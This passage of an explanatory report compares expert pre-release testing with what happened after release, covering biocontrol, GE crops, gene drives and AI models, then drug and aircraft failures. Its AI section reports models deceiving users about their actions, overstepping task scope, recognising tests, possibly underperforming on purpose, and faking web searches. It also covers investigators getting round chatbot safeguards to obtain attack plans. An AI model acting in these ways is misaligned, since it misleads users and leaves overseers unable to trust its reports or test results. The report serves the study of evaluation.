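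The four mistakes on tested plants came from differences between the test and the field. One beetle fed on sunflowers because pollen from its usual host had landed on them. A moth was released from a different population than the one tested. The other two insects had been given only choice tests, but in the field an insect can emerge when the weed is at the wrong stage of growth, which leaves it no choice. None of the four mistakes led to significant harm.

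### Harm that reviewers could have foreseen

The thistle seed weevil did much more damage, although European surveys had already found it on several kinds of thistle. In the 1960s, testers tried it on only one native North American thistle, and checked only whether adult weevils would feed on the plant. They established that the weevil was safe for crops, and it was released in the United States in 1969. It now attacks Pitcher's thistle, a federally threatened species, and population models predict that the plant will decline.

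The weevil's release resembles cases where someone notices a danger and is overruled, but there may have been little objection to overrule. At the time, the people deciding on the release gave great weight to ranchers' losses from foreign thistles and did not regard damage to native thistles as a serious harm, so a better test of the weevil's diet might not have changed their decision.

The cactus moth shows a different weakness of expert review, which is that an organism approved in one country can spread to another. After the moth had controlled weedy cacti in Australia, Caribbean authorities released it in 1957 against native cacti that they considered weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, where it threatens several native cacti, including a critically endangered one. The Caribbean governments had the legal right to approve the moth, but nobody in Florida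 had agreed to it. Of the 457 agents that Hinz and colleagues reviewed, 67 spread to other countries naturally or by accident, and 14 of those attacked plants other than their targets there.

### How much harm goes unrecorded

Systematic checks after release are rare, and many records come from chance observations. New Zealand probably checks most thoroughly. Eight of the 50 agents released there (16%) have attacked other plants. But researchers had properly surveyed only 33 of the 50, and the rate is 24% when counting only those 33. The worldwide figure of 13% may therefore be much too low.

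Both reviews argue that people would have noticed serious damage to a plant population. That is plausible for a conspicuous thistle, but less so for a scarce plant that nobody counts. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* cites another review as arguing that some attacks go undetected or unreported. Hinz works for CABI, an organisation that develops and tests agents, although Hinz's review acknowledges the gaps in its data.

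Host-specificity tests also reveal very little about indirect effects. Gall flies released against knapweed became food for deer mice, whose numbers rose. Beetles released against saltcedar, an invasive shrub, stripped the leaves from places where an endangered bird nests, and the United States barred people from moving the beetles between states. Suckling and Sforza consider lasting harm unproven in both cases, but they note that nobody had predicted the ecological changes that followed at least a few releases. These changes may be the closest examples in the record of dangers that nobody imagined, though neither review shows how common they are.

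### False alarms in weed control

Caged insects usually accept more plants than wild ones do, so host-specificity tests produce many false alarms. In South Africa, a leaf beetle proposed for use against a foreign nightshade developed on aubergines and native plants in the laboratory. Researchers argued for releasing it because it had never been a pest of aubergines in its native range. The beetle now controls the weed over large areas, and the only recorded attack on another plant was in a private aubergine patch.

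In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues reviewed five successful weed biocontrol agents in the United States. Tests had generally predicted the risks to other plants correctly or overestimated them. The researchers compared the five with insects that regulators had recently rejected, and concluded that regulators would probably reject all five today. Because the researchers chose agents that had succeeded, the study can't show how many of the rejected insects would have been safe.

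Rejecting a safe agent means the weed continues to do damage or must be controlled with herbicide. A study summarised by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, found that releases had achieved some control of 65.7% of the weeds they targeted. Critics doubt the strength of such evidence. According to the Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers both had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect.

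### The cane toad

Australia's release of the cane toad in 1935 is probably the best-known failure of biological control. Native beetles were damaging sugar cane in Queensland, and government entomologists had heard that the toad controlled similar pests in Puerto Rico. One of them, Reginald Mungomery, brought 101 live toads from Hawaii in June. By 19 August they had bred, and he released 2,400, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. Nobody had studied how the toads might affect the environment or checked whether they would eat the beetles.

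Experts reviewed the plan to release cane toads in Queensland in a sense, since it met quarantine rules and had government approval. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit. In late 1935 he persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases, but the sugar industry and the Queensland government lobbied against the ban, and the prime minister lifted it in September 1936. The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles they were meant to control. Their poison kills many native predators, and they are still moving west by an estimated 40 to 60 km a year, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

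Much of the good record of weed control seems to come from choosing specialised insects in the first place, so testing probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the toad and the weed agents. A toad eats almost any small animal, whereas many plant-eating insects can survive on only a few related plants. Before 1960, when weed agents had little or no testing, about 82% of them had no recorded attacks on plants other than their target, though the true figure was probably lower because early attacks often went unrecorded.

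### Genetically engineered crops

By 2016, farmers had been growing genetically engineered crops on a large scale for about 20 years. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale differed from conventional crops in their risks to human health. It also found no conclusive evidence that the engineered crops had caused environmental problems, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

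Some environmental effects were positive. Many engineered crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that make them poisonous to certain insects. According to the National Academies, farmers growing these crops generally lost less of their harvest and used less insecticide, and their farms tended to have a wider variety of insects than farms growing similar crops without the trait.

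This record is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the testing helped. Reviewers may have kept dangerous crops off the market, or companies may have proposed few dangerous ones.

Testing did stop one crop, a soybean intended mainly for animal feed. Soybeans contain little methionine, a nutrient that animals need, so a seed company added a gene for a methionine-rich protein from Brazil nuts. Brazil nuts were already known to cause allergies, so Nordlee and colleagues tested the protein on blood samples from nine people with that allergy, as reported in *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans* (1996). Antibodies from eight of them bound to the protein. In skin tests, three people reacted to the engineered soybean but not to the ordinary one. The company dropped the product before it went on sale.

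The testers succeeded because they knew which allergy to look for and could find people who had it. If the gene had come from an organism people had never eaten, there would have been no allergic patients whose blood could be tested, and the testers would have had to rely on less direct signs, such as whether the protein resembled known allergens or survived digestion.

The clearest problem with engineered crops has been evolved resistance. When a Bt crop kills nearly all of a pest, the few insects that can tolerate the poison survive and breed with each other. Weeds evolve resistance in the same way when farmers spray the same herbicide year after year on crops engineered to withstand it. The 2016 report called such resistance a "major agronomic problem", according to GeekWire.

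Experts had expected insects to become resistant to Bt crops. US regulators required many farmers to plant some ordinary crops near their Bt crops, so that susceptible insects would survive and mate with resistant ones. Resistance depends on how farmers use a crop over many years, so examining the plant before sale could not show how soon resistance would appear. Organisms released to control weeds could in theory evolve too, by adapting to new plants, but Suckling and Sforza found no significant evidence that they had.

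### The hornless cattle

Farmers usually remove the horns of dairy calves, which is painful. Recombinetics, an American company, edited the DNA of dairy cattle to include a variant that makes some other breeds naturally hornless. In 2016, it reported two healthy hornless bulls and said that sequencing had revealed no unintended changes elsewhere in their genomes.

The company had used a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, to get the hornless variant into the cells. In 2019, Alexis Norris, a scientist at the FDA, was trying out unfinished software and chose the company's published data as a convenient test. According to The Counter's *FDA finds a surprise in gene-edited cattle*, she found that one bull still contained the plasmid, including genes for antibiotic resistance. The FDA team's paper, *Template plasmid integration in germline genome-edited cattle* (Norris, Lee and colleagues),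 reports that the plasmid and an extra copy of the hornless variant had been inserted exactly where the company had made its edit.

Young, Mansour and colleagues (2019) confirmed the finding in *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull* by comparing the bull's DNA with the plasmid's sequence. All six of his calves were healthy and hornless, so examining them would not have revealed that four had inherited the plasmid.

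The evidence was already in the developer's data, but the developer missed it because it did not look for plasmids. The problem was foreseeable, since other researchers had already found plasmids stuck in the DNA of edited fish and mice. Recombinetics now screens for them. An FDA official told The Counter that the resistance genes were unlikely to work in cattle because the DNA that switches them on is designed for bacteria. The finding therefore shows that the developer's checks were incomplete, but it does not show that the cattle were dangerous.

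The FDA caught the error only by luck before the cattle went on sale. Brazilian regulators had decided in October 2018 that the project needed no special oversight, and the company was preparing to send semen from the affected bull. The FDA's Heather Lombardi, who worked on the study, later said the study gave regulators good reason to analyse such data themselves.

### Gene drives and the limits of a small trial

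An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive causes one copy to be passed to nearly all of them, so a trait can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Target Malaria, a research consortium, is developing drives that would reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example by making females sterile.

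The researchers first watch modified mosquitoes breed with wild ones in small cages, then move to larger indoor cages that imitate natural conditions. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* reports that they compare how long the mosquitoes live, how they bite, how well they transmit disease and whether they resist insecticide, and use mathematical models to predict how the gene drive would spread. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes a study published in December 2025 in which a drive that produced mostly male offspring eliminated caged populations without resistance to it emerging. That is encouraging, but a cage holds a tiny fraction of the mosquitoes in a region, and a mutation too rare to appear in the cage could appear in the wild.

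With most organisms, the next step would be a small release that researchers could monitor and, if necessary, end. Oxitec, a biotechnology company, ran such a trial in the Florida Keys using mosquitoes without a gene drive. The added gene killed female offspring and lasted only about three generations, according to Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended*.

A small release of a gene drive may not stay small. Suppose that mosquitoes mate at random, that the drive always copies itself and that it does them no harm. A mosquito then escapes the drive only if it inherits an ordinary copy of the gene from both parents. If the drive starts with a share q of all the copies, the share of ordinary copies after n generations is

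(1 − q)^(2^n)

Starting from a frequency of 1%, the gene drive reaches about 72% after seven generations and over 99% after nine. A release a hundred times smaller delays the spread by only about seven generations. Real drives would spread more slowly, especially those that make females sterile, and scattered populations or resistance might stop them. Still, the calculation shows why a smaller trial does not reliably contain a drive.

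Step-by-step testing assumes that people can stop after a bad result, but the first open trial of a drive of this kind could become the full release. Researchers have proposed starting on isolated islands, or using drives designed to fade out or stay local. These would make a trial safer but less informative about a drive meant to cross a continent. Monitoring can't reverse a release. *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* draws lessons on monitoring from biological control, though systematic monitoring has been one of that field's weak points.

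Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. The Target Malaria consortium hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, so if gene drives work, waiting for more evidence could also lead to many deaths. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's activities there in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Researchers in Uganda are studying mosquitoes engineered to produce more males, but without a gene drive.

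## Comparisons of AI test results with behaviour in use

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can keep a record of most conversations with it, so researchers can compare what testers reported before release with how the model behaved after release. They have only recently begun to do this systematically, and many of them work for the companies whose models they study.

### What tests have caught

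In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also overstepped its scope by continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

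OpenAI already had tests for both faults, so they were known hazards, and the testers had the older model to compare against. Managers also acted on the warning, unlike in some of the drug cases. The decision probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position, since Mowshowitz judged its rival Anthropic to be ahead at the time. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base.

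Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much harm its decision to halt the rollout prevented. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. If OpenAI retrains the model and it then passes the same tests, that will be weaker evidence of safety than a pass the first time would have been.

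The extra biological safeguards of 2025 are harder to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May, and OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, though neither had shown that they would. Adding safeguards when a danger can't be ruled out gives some protection even if the tests are inconclusive, provided the company is strict about what counts as ruling it out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially on biological threats, where models often score well.

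OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute had begun attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that May, before either was public, and had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but found two security holes only when it attacked the released version. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the holes within one business day.

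### Three reasons for the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. A model can often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. And some dangerous abilities are hard to test without asking the model to do something dangerous.

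Anthropic made similar criticisms in November 2026, in a paper on how to build better safety tests. According to Business Standard, the paper criticised the use of refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well while giving no help to people in a crisis. It also criticised single-question tests. Anthropic gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner, where each question may look harmless even though the conversation as a whole does not.

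Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Under this rule, a model with a 1% chance of giving a bad reply each time would pass 99% of single-question tests but only about 90% of ten-reply conversations (0.99^10), even if the user never adapts.

The automated graders that score these tests tend to favour long answers, and they may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that results also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the answer options. Anthropic itself said that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company relies on such tests to justify its releases, so it had little to gain from exaggerating their weaknesses.

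Bengio and colleagues' second reason is that benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and they cite two studies. In one, researchers at Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

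Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only after release, but the study seems to support only the weaker conclusion that standard benchmarks can miss them. The Oxford team found the errors in controlled experiments, partly by adding emotional remarks to ordinary test questions, and a developer could have done the same before release. The benchmarks missed the errors because nobody had thought that a friendlier tone might make a model less accurate.

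Bengio and colleagues report that in the other study, which was medical, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications*, a review of the field, describes what may be the same work much more favourably. It describes a validation programme called RWE-LLM, involving thousands of clinicians, that processed over 300,000 clinical interactions and detected errors well. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a programme that detects errors well will report a lot of them. If both refer to the same study, it shows that a very large and realistic test can find such errors, but not that only patients could have found them.

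The third reason is that testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks suggests that testers seldom look for behaviour that nobody has predicted, since only 2 of the benchmarks tested for it. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

The two exceptions show that looking for the unexpected can work. In one, researchers used language models to write many new tests, which revealed problems that grew worse as models became larger. In the other, several models interacted and showed herding behaviour that would not appear in a test of one model. Baronchelli similarly argues that the behaviour of AI agents in a group can change with the group's size. He cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a reason to take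 this seriously.

### Danger on paper and in the laboratory

Tests can also overstate a danger. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to solve practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. In a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet.

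A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested whether such knowledge helps people with no laboratory training do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was far from statistically significant.

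Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a significant result. The secondary results, by contrast, slightly favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a small hindrance and a substantial benefit.

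The trial gives good evidence that the AI models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. A written test gives the model a clear question, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately. Much of the lab work also depends on manual skill.

This result doesn't show that the safeguards of 2025 were unnecessary. The companies had said only that they couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial can't fully rule it out either. The trial also tested novices, and someone with a biology degree might gain more from the same advice. It used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the more capable models released since would help.

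### When a model recognises the test

Test results are harder to compare with behaviour in use if the model can distinguish between the two settings. Testers usually measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by reading the model's output, including the reasoning it produces before it answers, and counting how often it writes that it is in a test. They then count the same kind of remark in real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the testing of a newer model, explains that if these remarks are much more common in tests than in real use, the tests are probably contrived and the model may behave differently after release.

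The count can overstate or understate how often a model recognises a test. The Beam team expected a high count on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) because the model sometimes points out that the user is attempting one. Pointing this out may be a good habit, and it is just as useful with a real attacker. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the Beam team doesn't treat silence as evidence that the model is unaware.

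In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This result was better evidence than the 13% figure because it showed that suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour.

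Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a similar effect in a study with OpenAI in the same month. The researchers trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 sets of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models remarked more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added such remarks to the models' reasoning, and more common when they removed them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

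According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic states in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods of measuring this are imperfect. The company also considers it possible that a model would deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

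A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can weaken a pass. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, its chance of getting through n tests without misbehaving is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − a))^n

The table uses 500 tests. The last column assumes that the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and that a safe model always passes.

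| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a dangerous model passes all 500 | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% | 38% |
| 99% | 95% | 49% |

A dangerous model that recognises half the tests is still unlikely to pass all 500, so moderate awareness has a limited effect on the reliability of the results. If it recognises 99% of them, a pass is almost worthless, because the chance that the model is dangerous barely drops from 50%. The calculation assumes that the model has an independent chance of recognising each test. If it always recognises one kind of test, any number of tests of that kind will reveal nothing.

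A model's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on a failed test than on a passed one, since a model that misbehaves when it thinks someone is checking may well do so when it thinks nobody is. A failure could still be a false alarm if the model broke a rule because it took the situation to be a harmless exercise.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make tests more realistic is to take them from real use. OpenAI introduced tests of this kind in 2025 as production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, then examined how well an improved version predicted what OpenAI's models did after release. All of them work at OpenAI. The method has five steps:

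1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that as the forecast.
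5. After release, apply the same counting procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before seeing the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

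Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted an increase or decrease 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and they cover only forbidden content. Where the two could be compared, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, only slightly better than chance. Tests chosen for their difficulty can show how a model responds to an attack, but they seem to provide very little information about whether ordinary users will see more or less misbehaviour.

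The forecasts of actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. However, even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Williams and colleagues compared their method with one such forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Before seeing the results, they predicted that their method would be more accurate. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average.

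The new method did better than the simple assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed most, by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the cases developers care about, but developers can't identify them beforehand, so they can't know when to trust the simulation over the simple assumption.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator while letting the user think it has run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the simulated setting. Most of their largest errors persisted, so the errors came from the simulation, particularly its imitation of outside tools, more than from any change in what users were asking. They estimate that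 with a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

This weakness matters more as models take on tasks that involve searching the web and operating other software. It may also be getting harder to fix. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its tests that give models internet access after several incidents. Closing off the test environment protects outsiders, but makes the environment less like the setting where customers will use the model.

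For unforeseen risks, the most important step is the search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that this search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the model's release, when the behaviour was new. They established this after the release, so it is weaker evidence than a discovery made in time to affect one. They also estimate that they could expect to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, this corresponds to roughly 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour. At 100 million conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

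More fundamentally, the same AI grader judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it can't detect some kind of harm, it will find none before or after release, and the forecast will look perfect. The simulation also examines only the model's next reply, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. The data left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's coding product and anyone who attached a file.

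Even so, the method has an advantage over traditional tests. The models' rate of evaluation awareness in the simulation was much closer to the rate in real traffic, presumably because most of the test material was real. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were less accurate but still informative, so outside researchers could check a company's claims without access to its private records.

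### Covert tests by government investigators

Random samples of conversations contain few determined attackers. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to a scenario about damaging the electricity grid. The developers didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

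MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four products refused some requests, but that the investigators bypassed every product's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing each. After consulting experts and visiting sites, the GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions mistakes in the plans, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

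Companies had known about this hazard for years and had tested their products for it, so the result can't show how well testers catch unforeseen risks. It does show that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that prewritten prompts failed on all four products, and that the investigators succeeded only when they adapted their prompts to the answers. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that only three fell short of its current policies, a pass rate of 99%, but the investigators considered the test a success for the attacker.

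The GAO's four tests are too few for statistical analysis, and the products can't be ranked because they were tested on different scenarios. Anthropic questioned whether the AI products gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, and the GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. Hong and colleagues' trial included such a comparison and found little or no advantage for novices in the laboratory, but the work there required very different skills from the GAO's scenarios. OpenAI objected that the GAO hadn't always separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators.

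The companies responded that they had since strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI took the requests that had produced the 325 replies and reran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Even if it is correct, it is weak evidence, because the investigators had succeeded by adapting their requests after refusals, and rerunning recorded requests doesn't test that.

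### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that looking for safety in a model alone is a mistake. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. A marketer and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive text, and the harm depends on information the model doesn't have, such as where the link in the email leads. They conclude that defences should mostly lie outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email. If they are right, no test of the model alone can establish that it is safe, however thorough the test.

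Much of the evidence fits this view. Whether the questions in Anthropic's romance-scam example are harmful depends on who asks them. Hong and colleagues found that knowledge that looked alarming in a written test gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A model's effects can also depend on the other models it works with.

But GPT-6.1 Astra poses a problem for the strongest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In OpenAI's tests, it deceived users more than its predecessor did, and an agent that misreports its own actions is worse for almost any user. Williams and colleagues also had different models continue the same conversations and found different rates of misbehaviour, and those differences must have come from the models. The argument is more convincing for misuse, where the danger comes from the user's intentions, than for faults in the model's own conduct.

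Even those faults depend partly on context. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in real use over time and found that its frequency often varied more while a single model was in service than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models, and a company can change such instructions at any time after testing.

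## Investigations of failures that passed expert testing

When a product fails badly after expert testing, investigators can often see records that outsiders never do. They read internal messages, question the testers and rerun the original tests. Their reports can therefore explain how the testers missed a danger, which a count of withdrawn drugs can't.

Four well-documented cases involve an experimental medicine, an airliner, a chatbot update and a series of AI security tests. In the medicine and security-test cases, the harm happened during testing.

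### TGN1412

TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a protein on the surface of immune cells called T cells, and switched those cells on without the other signal they normally need. In earlier tests, it had mainly multiplied the kinds of T cell that restrain inflammation, and researchers had seen no toxic effects.

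*TGN1412*, a review of the drug's development, explains that researchers tested the drug in monkeys because the part of CD28 outside the cell is identical in those monkeys and in humans. The monkeys received repeated doses of 5 to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. The planned dose for human volunteers was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 1/500 of the highest dose in monkeys.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the six in intensive care, describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (2006). Staff at the research unit had given the infusions ten minutes apart. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion, so staff had probably started most of the infusions before anyone felt ill.

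All six men had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory molecules. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. They all survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

The MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, found no errors in how the drug was made, diluted or given. It described the earlier testing as "apparently adequate", according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. Independent researchers, however, argued that TeGenero's preliminary work was incomplete and that regulators had not seen all of the data.

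Scientists at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), a UK government laboratory, found the explanation. NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on* recounts that they first added the drug to human blood cells and saw no reaction, as the original testers had. Then, partly by luck, they tried drying the drug onto a plastic plate with a hairdryer. Human cells on the plate reacted more strongly than they did to the most powerful stimulant in the laboratory, while monkey cells still did not react much.

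Later research found a likely reason for the difference. Humans have the protein CD28 on their effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to threats the body has met before. The monkeys have it on other T cells but not on these. The original testers had checked that CD28 had the same structure in both species, but not that the same cells carried it. *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody design, adds that the drug also had to attach to receptors on other cells to have its effect, and suggests that researchers underestimated this part of the explanation.

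The danger therefore appeared only in conditions unlike the test. Testing more monkeys would not have helped, because none could have had this reaction. The general kind of harm was less surprising, since scientists already knew that drugs acting on CD28 could make cells release inflammatory molecules.

*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that an expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations. One was to seek outside expert advice on higher-risk drugs. The group also endorsed choosing the first dose by working up from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. Researchers had usually worked down from the highest dose that did no harm in animals. Researchers later retested the antibody, starting at about a thousandth of the dose used in the London trial, and volunteers tolerated it.

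The group also recommended giving the first dose to one person and watching for a reaction before treating others, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. This would probably have spared five of the six men in London, even if nobody had suspected what was wrong with the drug. But it protects people only from harm that appears quickly. Even a wait of a few months would not have revealed the leukaemia that some gene therapies caused years later.

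The London trial protected future patients by exposing a dangerous dose before the drug went on sale, but it harmed the volunteers. Earlier tests had persuaded the experts that the trial was safe to run.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle more like its predecessors. MCAS could adjust the tail to push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

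In October 2018, false readings from one of these sensors repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, false readings on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a crash that killed 157.

Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. After simulator trials, they rated such a failure "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". The rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours and forbid any design in which a single fault could cause one. For major failures, the limit is about one in 100,000 hours. The lower rating therefore allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two.

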